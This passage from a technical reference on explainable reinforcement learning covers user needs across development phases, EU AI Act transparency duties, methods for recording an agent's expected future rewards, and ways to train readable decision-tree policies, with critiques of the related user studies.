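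The HIV agent was a deep Q-network, which in its standard form gives no measure of confidence in its Q-values and doesn't learn from doctors' reactions. Confidence measures and learning from feedback are requirements on the learning algorithm, but they came up only after training. Asking the same three people at the start would probably have revealed them sooner.

### Different users at different stages

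Different people work with an agent over its lifetime. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent's development into four phases and list who needs explanations in each.

| Phase | What people do | Who needs explanations | What the explanations should be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Define the states, actions and reward | Reinforcement learning experts | Comparable between versions; simple for quick checks, detailed for close inspection |
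| Learning | Give the agent feedback, advice or demonstrations | Domain and reinforcement learning experts | Understandable to domain experts; quick enough for fluent interaction |
| Evaluation | Decide whether the agent is ready | Domain and reinforcement learning experts | A summary of the behaviour that works for large models and allows comparison with an untrained one |
| Deployment | Use the agent in practice | End users | Fast, clear, concise and unobtrusive |

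The running example is a robot that navigates a forest. During development, an engineer may want to know whether a mistake in the reward is preventing the robot from reaching its target. During learning, a forestry expert might tell the robot which paths are passable. During evaluation, experts test it with unreachable targets and faulty commands. Once the robot is in use, the operator mainly needs to know what it plans to do and when it is uncertain, perhaps through a warning light.

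Retzlaff and colleagues argue that thinking about explanations during development avoids costly changes later. They also criticize research on explainable AI for relying on what researchers assume to be a good explanation. But end users appear only in the last phase of their scheme. They adapted the scheme from standard software development models and left out the requirements-gathering stage because they focused on deployment.

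That omission matters because Retzlaff and colleagues call deployment the most demanding phase, when explanations have to be accurate, relevant, fast and easy to take in all at once. Even the warning light needs an estimate of the agent's uncertainty, which the developers have to arrange for. It would be better to consult operators before the first phase and keep the rest of the scheme as it is.

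According to Mehmeti and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency divides explanations by purpose into those for developers, those for end users during operations, and those for later governance and maintenance. The four phases have no separate place for the people responsible for governance and maintenance.

Someone investigating an incident months later might need to know what the agent observed, how it rated its options, and which version of the policy was running. A controller has no time to read most of this during a shift. Developers can add a log of this information after training, but they must do so before the incident, and the log can contain only quantities that the agent computes.

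### Which needs must be settled before training

Not every user need has to influence the learning algorithm. The following table is this reference's own synthesis, based on questions that users asked or that researchers expected them to ask.

| User's question | What the algorithm or its developers must supply | Settle it before training? |
|---|---|---|
| What information affected this decision? | Inputs that mean something to the user, and a way to measure their influence | The inputs, yes; the measurement, no |
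| When does it take this action? | A summary of the policy, such as a surrogate tree | No, unless users must read the policy itself |
| Why not the other action? | Ratings of both actions, or a similar state in which the agent would choose the other one | Often no; yes if users want the ratings split by goal |
| What is it trying to achieve? | The outcomes that the agent expects, or a plan | Usually yes; a good simulator can show what the policy would do, but not what the agent expected |
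| How sure is it? | A measure of uncertainty for each rating | Usually yes |
| Can it learn from my correction? | A way for feedback to change the policy | Yes |

"Usually" leaves room for exceptions, since developers can sometimes train an extra model later to estimate a missing quantity, provided they check its fidelity.

The third question, for example, can be answered after training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents a software library that generates counterfactual explanations for trained agents by searching for a state in which the agent would have acted differently. The library was tested on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated sharing scheme. Each of its four methods found a counterfactual for 99 of the 100 states tried.

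The agent needed no special learning algorithm, but Gajcin and colleagues had to add a function that returns the simulator to any chosen moment, so that they could try different actions from the same point. A hospital can't return a patient to an earlier state, so a medical version would depend on an accurate simulator.

Speed was another constraint. Three of the methods search through possible courses of events, and took on average between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation. The fourth took less than a millisecond, but only after about 16 hours of preparation, and 18 per cent of its explanations described situations that counted as impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. A planner reviewing yesterday's bicycle transfers could wait three minutes, but an air traffic controller with two aircraft converging could not. A requirement that the system answer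 "why not the other action?" is therefore incomplete until someone has asked the users how quickly they need the answer.

### What European law requires at the design stage

The law will give providers of some systems a reason to plan explanations early. The EU AI Act's *Article 13* requires providers to design and develop high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is a person or organization, such as a hospital, that uses the system under its own authority. *Recital 72*, in the introduction explaining the Act's reasons, adds that this transparency should be in place before a system goes on the market.

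Article 13 also requires instructions for use. Where applicable, these must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. They must also cover the human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

Article 13 requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" but prescribes no method, so a post-hoc explanation might satisfy it as well as a readable policy would. It also does not require developers to consult anyone. A team could therefore comply without joint design or user involvement, though it would have to guess what its deployers can interpret.

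These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, Article 13 applies from 2 August 2028.

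The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which determines whether some systems count as high-risk. A system that only assists users or optimizes performance no longer qualifies. This could matter for reinforcement learning because agents are often used to make an existing process more efficient. For example, an agent that only reduces energy losses in a power grid might not count as a safety component, but one intended to prevent dangerous overloads might.

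Many agents in published research will be exempt from Article 13. The law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 13 does apply to a company that later turns the same algorithm into a high-risk product.

### When users are unknown or their needs change

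Algorithm researchers may object that they can't know their future users. Someone who invents a better form of Q-learning doesn't know whether it will be used in a hospital or a warehouse, so interviewing nurses would make little sense.

This objection is fair against consulting particular users, but weaker against planning for explanations. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which "why?" and "why not?" were the questions people most often asked intelligent systems. An algorithm researcher can prepare for such questions without knowing who will ask them, for example by making it possible to keep parts of the reward separate. The team that applies the algorithm can then consult its own users before training. However, the extra quantities take effort to learn and store, and some will turn out to be useless.

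Designing for users who disagree is also hard. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool, not based on reinforcement learning, that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Six of the clinicians said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient's condition and the decision are. Two mentioned staff experience, and one of them, a senior nurse, thought junior staff need explanations more.

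Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help to establish trust at first but matter less as clinicians become familiar with a tool. That may well be right, but the conclusion is based on what clinicians expect rather than on an observed decline. The researchers interviewed 14 clinicians about a prototype and did not follow them over months of use. None of the 14 used an AI-driven decision tool in their current work.

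Another finding suggests that developers should not leave the requirements entirely to users. The researchers showed clinicians correct alerts for which two explanation methods gave different reasons, or ranked the same reason differently. The clinicians were not very concerned, as long as the alert was accurate. But when two methods give conflicting reasons, at least one may be misleading about how the model works. Users who mainly care about the alert may never ask for fidelity to the model, so developers have to make it a requirement themselves.

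Differences in experience and workload mostly affect how much to show and when. Developers can leave those choices to the interface, so that a junior nurse could see the full explanation while a senior colleague switches it off. The learning algorithm only has to make the information available. Since needs change, it is sensible to record somewhat more than the first users request but display less of it, given how the controllers reacted to Falcon's plans.

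Some needs will still come as a surprise, like the HIV researcher's wish for an agent that adapts to physicians. Retzlaff and colleagues allow for this by letting a team return from evaluation to development. Consulting users early can reveal the needs they already know about, though the team may still have to retrain its agent.

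## Recording what the agent expects while it learns

An ordinary deep Q-network doesn't store a plan that a controller could look at. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove that developers cannot in general recover an agent's expectations from its Q-values after training, so the agent has to record them while it learns. They propose recording every state the agent expects to visit. Methods that need fewer computing resources record only part of this, such as which kinds of reward the agent expects, or when it expects them.

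### What a Q-value leaves out

The proof uses an agent that chooses to move up or down, then chooses again, and receives a reward only after the second move. Rewards are not discounted for arriving later.

| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |

Once the agent has learned this, both first moves have a Q-value of 2, because it will pick the better second move in either case. The starting position is therefore also worth 2. Going up twice and going down twice both give this value, so it doesn't show which one the agent expects to do.

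The Q-learning update discards the information. Suppose there were one more state before the start, with a single action called "enter". The agent would update the Q-value of "enter" using the highest Q-value at the start, which is 2, without recording which move that value belongs to. Someone who later inspected "enter" would find a 2 and couldn't recover the route.

According to the theorem, this ambiguity makes a post-hoc explanation of the expected future impossible in any environment with more than one optimal policy. The proof requires such a tie, so it would not apply if going down twice earned 1.9, because only one policy would then be optimal. Ties do occur in practice, and the no-fly-zone agent probably faces one. Its start, the zone and the exit lie on a straight line, so passing on the left should earn as much as passing on the right.

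The proof also rests on one example, so it rules out a method that always works but not one that works in most cases. It concerns only what people can read from a single Q-value. In the example, someone with the whole table of Q-values and a map of the moves could see that after going up the agent will go up again, because 2 is more than 1. However, the underlying problem is wider than the theorem and can arise without a tie. A guaranteed reward of 2 and an even chance of 4 or nothing both give a Q-value of 2.

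Running the trained agent forward in a simulator doesn't reliably show what it learned to expect either. The outcome can differ if, for example, the agent learned from a small store of old experience or conditions have changed since training.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) relies on observed behaviour alone. A person suggests goals the agent might have, such as delivering soup, and the method uses past actions and states to calculate how strongly the agent appears to be pursuing each one. Because the method doesn't use the agent's values, the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it can't distinguish a mistaken expectation from other causes of odd behaviour.

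### Counting the states the agent expects to visit

Yau and colleagues call their record a belief map, H. For each action a in each state s, H(s, a) is a list with one entry for every combination of state and action in the environment. Each entry is the number of times the agent expects to reach that combination, with later visits counting for less. The agent updates the list whenever it updates the Q-value:

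H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The rule is the Q-learning update with the reward replaced by 1(s, a), which marks the current visit.

Suppose every count and Q-value in the two-move example starts at 0, the learning rate α is 0.5, and the agent goes up twice in each of its first two attempts. On the first attempt, the second move earns a reward of 2, so its Q-value rises to 1. Its count of visits to itself rises to 0.5. The first move's count for itself also rises to 0.5, but its Q-value stays at 0 because the agent updated it before any reward had arrived.

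On the second attempt, the Q-value of the first move rises to 0.5. The move's list now contains 0.75 visits to itself, which earn nothing, and 0.25 visits to the second move, which earns 2. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-value, 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. With more attempts, both counts approach 1 and the Q-value approaches 2. The list then shows the route the agent expects to take, which a reader can't tell from the Q-value alone.

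This equality holds after every update. Write H(s, a)·R for the total obtained by multiplying every count by its reward and adding up the results. At the start, H(s, a)·R and Q(s, a) are both 0. Now assume that they are equal for every state and action before some update, and multiply the whole update rule by the rewards. The single visit becomes the reward r. The list for the next state becomes Q(s′, a*), which is the highest Q-value there. The result is

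H(s, a)·R ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The right-hand side is the ordinary Q-learning update, so the two quantities are still equal afterwards, and by induction they always are. The counts are therefore faithful in a strict sense, because they break down the number the agent uses to choose its action. They may still be a bad forecast of what will happen, and they are useful partly because they can show where the agent's expectations are wrong.

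The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. In blackjack, the same decision with the same hand can win or lose, so Yau and colleagues added four end states to the game, for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

Their blackjack agents show how an expectation can differ from a forecast. A player draws cards ("hits") or stops ("sticks"), and loses by going over 21 ("going bust"). One agent had learned from a small, fixed store of past games and tended to stick too early. A simulation would reveal this habit but not its cause. The belief map for a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5 shows that the agent overestimated how often it would eventually go bust after hitting. A developer who sees this knows to give the agent more varied experience.

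The guarantee does not hold for deep networks. The proof by induction requires the counts and the Q-values to agree at the start, but they don't because developers start a network with random weights. In a table, such a mismatch fades as learning goes on, but in a network, adjusting the weights for one state also changes the outputs for others, so new mismatches can appear at any time. Yau and colleagues found that a network still learned useful but fuzzier maps for a game in which a taxi collects a passenger. However, they warn that a wrong map could lead people to try to fix an agent that has nothing wrong with it.

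The other drawback is the size of the belief map. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so it has 3,000 Q-values. A complete belief map has 3,000 counts for each Q-value, or 9 million in total. For a game of balancing a pole on a cart, the network that learns the map has about 4 million weights, while the one that plays the game has about 68,000. Yau and colleagues accept that the method suits small problems that are easy to picture. For larger ones, they suggest counting concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of states.

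### Splitting the value by kind of reward

Reward decomposition is much cheaper because the agent tracks only a few kinds of reward. In an early version, Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, had programmers label the kinds of reward in their code. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, then worked out how an agent should learn a separate Q-value for each kind c:

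Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a*) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Here r_c is the reward of kind c, and a* is the next action with the highest total over all kinds. Every kind has to use the same a*, as an invented illustration with the no-fly-zone agent shows. Let "route" cover progress and the exit, and let "safety" cover the zone and the edge of the grid. Partway through training, the aircraft turns left and moves slightly away from its target, for a route reward of −2 and a safety reward of 0. In its new state, the agent's estimates are:

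| Next action | Route | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 130 | −1 | 129 |
| Hold heading | 140 | −5 | 135 |
| Turn right | 150 | −60 | 90 |

Holding the heading has the highest total, so both kinds use that row. With γ = 0.99, the new estimate for the left turn just made is −2 + 0.99 × 140 = 136.6 for route and 0.99 × (−5) = −4.95 for safety. They add up to 131.65, the same value ordinary Q-learning would calculate from the total of 135.

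An older method picks the best row separately for each kind of reward. It would compute the route estimate from 150 and the safety estimate from −1, giving 146.5 and −0.99. The sum is almost 14 too high. Worse, the two estimates describe different flights, one that turns right towards the exit and one that turns left away from the zone. A controller who read them together would think a single flight could achieve both.

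Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the same fault in a small treasure-hunting game. An agent trained with the older method stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. It estimated gold as if it could still collect gold elsewhere, and treasure as if it would take the treasure later. An explanation can therefore mislead even when it is built into the agent. The researchers prove that, with the shared a*, each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy, provided the agent stores its values in a table.

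To explain a choice, their interface subtracts the parts for one action from the parts for another and draws the differences as bars. Each kind of reward adds a bar to read, and the version of a moon-landing game they used has eight kinds. They therefore pick out the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If an action's advantages are 9, 6 and 2 and its disadvantages total 12, the user needs to see only the 9 and the 6.

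The agent needs one output per action for each kind of reward, which is a small addition. It is harder for the designer to divide the reward into parts that mean something to users, and for the simulator to report each part separately. Even then, users cannot tell from the parts when or where something will happen. For example, they cannot tell from a high safety value on which side the aircraft will pass the zone.

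### Splitting the value by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, divide the Q-value by when the reward arrives. For each action the agent predicts the reward at each of the next N steps, plus a remainder for everything later:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γ E[r₁] + … + γᴺ⁻¹ E[rₙ₋₁] + remainder

E[r₁] is the average reward the agent expects one step after the first. The parts always add up to the Q-value because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. You can't recover the parts from the Q-value alone, since many lists of rewards have the same sum.

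Their example is a drone that can fly down past four coins worth 1 point each or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up, which look much alike. The lists do not:

| Path | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

Both paths offer 4 points, and the drone prefers the one that gives them sooner. Reward decomposition would show a user that one path has coins and the other a chest, but not when the drone expects to reach them.

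The agent learns the list by comparing each prediction after the first with one it makes a step later. For example, its prediction for three steps ahead should equal γ times the prediction it makes for two steps ahead after taking one step. The first prediction should match the reward the agent receives. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum of the predictions, as in ordinary Q-learning, the agent did not learn the right individual predictions.

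The experiments mostly used 40 steps, which is short for some tasks. The no-fly-zone agent needs about 315 steps to reach its target, so the reward for the exit would be included in the remainder for most of the flight. An agent can instead predict rewards for groups of steps. Forty groups of eight would cover 320 steps, but the user would know less precisely when to expect a reward.

The extra predictions had little effect on scores in three Atari games. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis (Towers, 2025), reports that training ran about 10 per cent slower, partly because of the retraining procedure rather than the predictions. Towers also acknowledges that people need some technical knowledge to read a chart of expected rewards, and therefore had GPT-4o, a large language model, turn the numbers into a sentence, with instructions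 to ignore values near zero. This makes the explanation easier to read but adds a step that can introduce errors.

### Predicting things that people can name

Embedded self-predictions give designers more freedom over what the agent predicts. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020), Lin, Lam and Fern start from features that people understand. For the no-fly-zone agent, a feature f could be 1 whenever the aircraft is within 2 nautical miles of the zone and 0 otherwise. For each feature, the agent learns F(s, a), the discounted total that it expects in future. With a table, the update would be

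F(s, a) ← F(s, a) + α [ f(s, a) + γ F(s′, a*) − F(s, a) ]

A function C, which the agent also learns, then turns the predictions into the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = C( F₁(s, a), F₂(s, a), … )

Reward decomposition and the belief map are special cases of this general form. It gives reward decomposition if the features are kinds of reward and C adds them up. It gives the belief map if there is one feature for every combination of state and action and C multiplies each prediction by its reward.

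"Embedded" means that the predictions are part of the calculation, so the agent cannot prefer an action for a reason that bypasses them. This is an advantage for fidelity. But the features have to cover everything that affects the reward. If none of them reflects how close the aircraft gets to its exit point, the agent can't learn to aim for it. And if C is a neural network, people can see the predictions but not how the agent combines them, so the designer needs another method to work out how much each one contributed.

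Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train extra networks next to it. Each of these influence predictors learns about one source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs, from the agent's own experience:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The vertical bars remove the minus sign from penalties, so U_c measures how strong an influence is, not whether it is good or bad. The formula also uses a separate best next action for each predictor, as the older form of reward decomposition did. The value of a predictor for the no-fly zone would therefore be high whenever the aircraft could soon enter the zone, even if the policy was certain to steer round it. That makes the value closer to a measure of how near a danger is than to a record of what the agent expects.

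When a user asks why the agent didn't do something else, the system simulates both courses of action and compares the average influences along them. This requires a simulator or a learned model of the environment. The system then produces a sentence such as "going down feels safer". Despite the friendly wording, "feels" refers only to a difference between two averages.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the predictors' fidelity by subtracting the negative influences from the positive ones and checking whether the agent chose the action with the highest result. In a simple grid, it did so in 72 per cent of cases, and in 83 per cent of those where at least one influence was strong. They also built 15 predictors for a game similar to Minecraft, using a different learning algorithm that followed the agent's own runs. The combined predictions differed from the agent's values by only about 3 per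 cent, so the predictors were a good guide in the game but a rather rough one in the grid.

### Showing the situation the agent was prepared for

Some agents already learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and can practise in the situations it predicts. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) add a reverse world model, which predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action in between.

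Suppose a user thinks a robot should have picked up a cup, but it walked past. The ordinary world model predicts what would have happened if the robot had picked it up. From that outcome, the reverse model generates a picture of an earlier scene in which the robot would have chosen to pick up the cup. If the picture shows the cup on the left of the stove and the real cup is on the right, the user can move the cup, even if they can't retrain the robot.

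Training the reverse model requires no new experience. The developers take the sequences the agent has already stored, remove the rewards and reverse their order. In the experiment, the reverse model had 25 million weights, as many as the forward model.

The picture shows a scene in which the action led to the right outcome during training. The policy would therefore probably choose the action there, and a developer can check by giving the policy the generated scene.

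### Adding these records to a finished agent

Towers and colleagues tested whether developers can add temporal reward decomposition to an already trained agent. The other answers in the table's third column are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | What developers add | Can they add it after training? | Who the explanation is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief map | Counts of expected visits to every state and action | Only in part: new runs show where the policy leads, not what the agent had learned to expect | Developers looking for faults |
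| Reward decomposition | A Q-value for each kind of reward | Yes, with new runs in which the reward comes in parts | Reinforcement learning experts at first |
| Temporal reward decomposition | A prediction for each future step | Yes, by retraining | Experts; other people through text summaries |
| Embedded self-predictions | Feature predictions from which the agent computes its Q-values | No, because the agent needs a new way of computing values | People who understand the chosen features |
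| Influence predictors | A network for each source of reward | Probably, with new or saved runs | People without AI expertise |
| Reverse world model | A second world model | Probably, if the developers kept the training data | People who can change the agent's surroundings |

Towers and colleagues trained new networks to replace published agents for Atari games. Each new agent learned first from the old agent's stored experience and then by playing, with a penalty for departing from the old policy. It came close to the old agent's scores within 4 million frames of play, about a tenth of what the original training needed.

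This doesn't contradict the theorem. Retraining supplies new experience, whereas the theorem concerns what people can read from values that already exist.

Towers suggests using the new agent either to replace the old one, in which case the predictions come from the same network that chooses the actions, or to explain the old one as a surrogate model. Towers supports the second use by showing that the two agents have similar Q-values. But this is weak evidence that the surrogate is faithful to the old agent, because agents with similar Q-values can expect different futures, as the two-move example shows.

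Developers can also leave a finished agent unchanged and explain how it balances several rewards. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes a way to do this for simulated robots that trade speed against energy use. The researchers sort short pieces of a robot's behaviour into groups, such as long leaps and short strides. Then they train a new policy with one group missing from the data and measure how speed and energy use change. The original training stays as it was, but every group requires another policy, so explaining an agent afterwards does not necessarily take less computation.

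### How people did with the explanations

Three of the methods have a user study by their own developers with an objective measure. None of these studies counts as user involvement.

| Method | People | Task | Correct with the explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal reward decomposition, with text summary | 100 | Identify which of four goals the agent had | 34.9% | 25% by guessing |
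| Influence predictors | 81 | Predict the agent's direction twice | 85.7% | 55.0% without an explanation |
| Reverse world model | 70 | Identify what had changed in the agent's surroundings | 64.9% | 26.5% without an explanation |

Yau and colleagues report no user study of belief maps. Juozapaitis and colleagues illustrate reward decomposition with case studies for experts. But Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested it with 124 people, as reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019).

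The percentages are not comparable because the tasks differ so much. Identifying a goal is probably the hardest. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and chose among the four goals.

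With temporal reward decomposition, people recognized the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time. Their accuracy for the other three goals works out at about 30 per cent. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs alone. The results give little evidence that they learned anything from the timing of rewards, which is what the method adds.

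The best explanation in the study was a post-hoc video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. People who saw it were right 53.0 per cent of the time. The two explanations that covered only the agent's next action did worst, at 28.7 per cent for a description in words and 22.5 per cent for a saliency map. Learning something about the future therefore seems to help people, but a recording of past behaviour conveyed it better than a list of the agent's predictions. The video also shows ghosts, dots and movement, which a list of expected rewards leaves out. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy for any of the four explanations.

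The study of influence predictors used a simpler task. An agent had to reach a green square, and participants predicted whether it would go up or down around a wall. Some coloured shapes on the way were dangerous, but nobody told the participants which. The researchers arranged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then gave an explanation and scored the participants' predictions in the next two rounds.

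Influence predictors had a statistically significant advantage over no explanation, but not over two simpler explanations. 66.7 per cent of people were right both times after seeing average Q-values for the two paths, and 63.2 per cent after seeing a heatmap of values. Each group had only about 20 people, so the gap between influence predictors and average Q-values amounts to four participants. The task also suited the method very well, because participants had to find out which shapes were dangerous and the explanation mentioned "dangerous blue obstacles". A plain label on the blue shapes might have worked equally well.

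A similar doubt applies to the reverse world model. Singh and colleagues trained agents to make coffee from a fictional recipe in a small simulated world, then tampered with the world, for example by moving or removing an object. Participants watched the agent fail and identified the cause by picking one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The 37 people who saw generated pictures did better than the 33 who didn't in all four situations. They took no longer and reported less mental effort.

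The results varied a lot with the kind of change. When the researchers moved an object that the recipe needed, 86.5 per cent of people with the pictures found the cause, compared with 33.3 per cent of those without them. When they removed an object that the recipe didn't need, the figures were 27.0 and 3.0 per cent.

However, Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that it would fail when anything changed. The reverse model was also trained only on that layout, so its pictures presumably showed parts of the original scene. Participants who had these pictures could solve the task by comparing them with the video, while the other group had no picture of the original scene. An ordinary screenshot from training might have helped as much as the reverse model did. A fairer test would give the second group such a screenshot, or use an agent trained in many layouts, whose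 expectations no single screenshot could show.

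## Restricting the policy to a form users can read

Even a controller who knows which rewards an agent expects can't read its policy, the rule that turns a state into an action, because the policy is a neural network. Developers can instead require the policy to take a form that people can read, such as a decision tree. The explanation is then exact, because people read the same tree that the agent follows. But trees are harder to train than networks, earn less reward on some tasks, and are hard for some people to read.

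A made-up decision tree for the no-fly-zone agent has two tests. If the aircraft's y-coordinate is above 30, the agent holds its heading. Otherwise, it turns left if the x-coordinate is above 20 and right if it isn't. This tree is too small to guide the aircraft along the route, but it has the same parts as a larger one. Each test compares one input with one number, and each path ends in an action. A rule list is a tree in which one result of each test leads straight to an action and the other leads to the next test, if there is one. A program can also contain arithmetic and loops.

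### Why gradient descent fails on a tree

Gradient descent improves a network by calculating how the result would change if each weight moved slightly. In the small tree, moving the threshold from 30 to 30.01 does not change the action for an aircraft at 25 or 35, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement. For an aircraft at 30.005, the action switches abruptly, which gives no usable slope either. The input that a test uses also cannot change gradually from the y-coordinate to the x-coordinate. Rule lists and programs have the same problems.

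Outside reinforcement learning, developers can grow a tree from a fixed table of labelled examples, adding whichever test looks best at each point. *SPOT* (2025) explains why this is not enough for a policy: each action affects which states come next, so developers have to judge the tree by everything that follows from its choices. Training is also unstable because changing a test near the top can send many states down entirely different paths, as Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*.

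### Training a tree directly

One solution is to soften the tests. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* replaces each yes-or-no answer with a number between 0 and 1:

μ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·s − φ)))

Here β holds a weight for each input, φ is the threshold, and α sets how sharply the answer changes around it. Suppose the y-coordinate has a weight of 1 and all other inputs have a weight of 0, with φ = 30 and α = 1. At y = 31, μ is 0.73, so the tree takes 73 per cent of its output from the "yes" branch and 27 per cent from the "no" branch. Since μ changes smoothly, gradient descent can adjust the weights and the threshold.

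Soft trees work better with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, than with Q-learning. In an example with four states and one threshold, the Q-learning update was zero at five values of the threshold, only one of which was correct, so training could stall at a wrong value. The policy-gradient update was zero only at 2.465, close to the correct value of 2.5.

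A soft tree is not readable because every test can mix all the inputs and every path contributes to the output. After training, the developers therefore keep only the input with the largest weight in each test and the most probable action at the end of each path. This simplification barely lowered the average reward on a pole-balancing task, from 500 to 499.5. On a spacecraft-landing task, the average reward fell from 97.9 to −88, and for a soft rule list in small StarCraft II battles, it fell from 11.3 to 0.7.

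Marton and colleagues avoid this last step with a method called SYMPOL. Whenever the agent acts, SYMPOL rounds the answer to each test to 0 or 1, so the agent always follows an ordinary tree. When calculating an update, it ignores the rounding and uses the gradient of the smooth curve. To stabilize training, it gradually increases the amount of experience collected between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount.

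In SYMPOL, the policy is a tree, but the critic, which estimates future reward during training, is still a neural network. Users can read what the agent will do in any state, but not what it predicts will happen afterwards. A readable policy therefore doesn't replace a belief map or a decomposed reward.

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, change the problem instead of the network. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of the states, actions and rewards that an agent faces.) The network that chooses actions never receives the aircraft's exact position. It receives only a lower and an upper bound for each input, and each decision goes as follows:

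1. The bounds start as wide as possible, for example with y between 0 and 40.
2. The agent takes either an ordinary action, such as a left turn, or an information-gathering action, such as comparing y with 30. The comparison costs a small penalty.
3. The result of a comparison tightens the bounds, for example to between 30 and 40, and the agent chooses again.
4. Once the agent takes an ordinary action, the aircraft moves and the bounds return to their widest values.

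Each comparison corresponds to a test in a tree, and each ordinary action to the end of a path. To write out the tree, the developers give the trained network the widest bounds, record what it chooses, and follow both possible results of each comparison. The tree matches the network's behaviour exactly. The penalty discourages unnecessary tests. A second network receives the full state during training, but it only estimates future reward and does not choose actions.

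The drawback is that the agent has to learn which comparisons to make as well as how to fly. Marton and colleagues argue that this can limit the method to very simple tasks, and Topin and colleagues tested it on three small problems.

### Imitating a trained network

Developers can also train an ordinary network first and fit a tree to its behaviour. The best-known method is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to several agents, describes the procedure:

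1. Run the latest tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the network.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample in which states where a mistake would be costly appear more often.
4. Fit a tree to the sample, and return to the first step.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that performed best.

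Running the tree matters because its small mistakes can lead to states the network never visited. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* found that imitations trained only on states the network visited did worse on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

The weight in the third step is the value of the state minus the Q-value of its worst action. If the network's Q-values are 129 for a left turn, 135 for holding the heading and 90 for a right turn, the state gets a weight of 45. If the right turn were worth 134, the weight would be only 6, and a mistake by the tree in that state would matter little.

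Even so, the small tree that performs best may be very different from the one that best imitates a network. Topin and colleagues show this with a car that travels 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane is safe but gives 10 per cent less reward, so staying in it yields a total of 45. The other lanes contain potholes, and the car loses 5 each time it drives over one. A deep tree can avoid most of the potholes, but a shallow one has too few tests to locate them. VIPER still trains the shallow tree to imitate an expert that weaves between potholes, and the resulting tree gets little reward. An agent trained with the same depth limit learned to use the first lane.

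This is a strong argument for joint design, because the readable form changed which behaviour was worth learning. But the researchers designed the road to have this property, so the example doesn't show how often imitation fails this badly.

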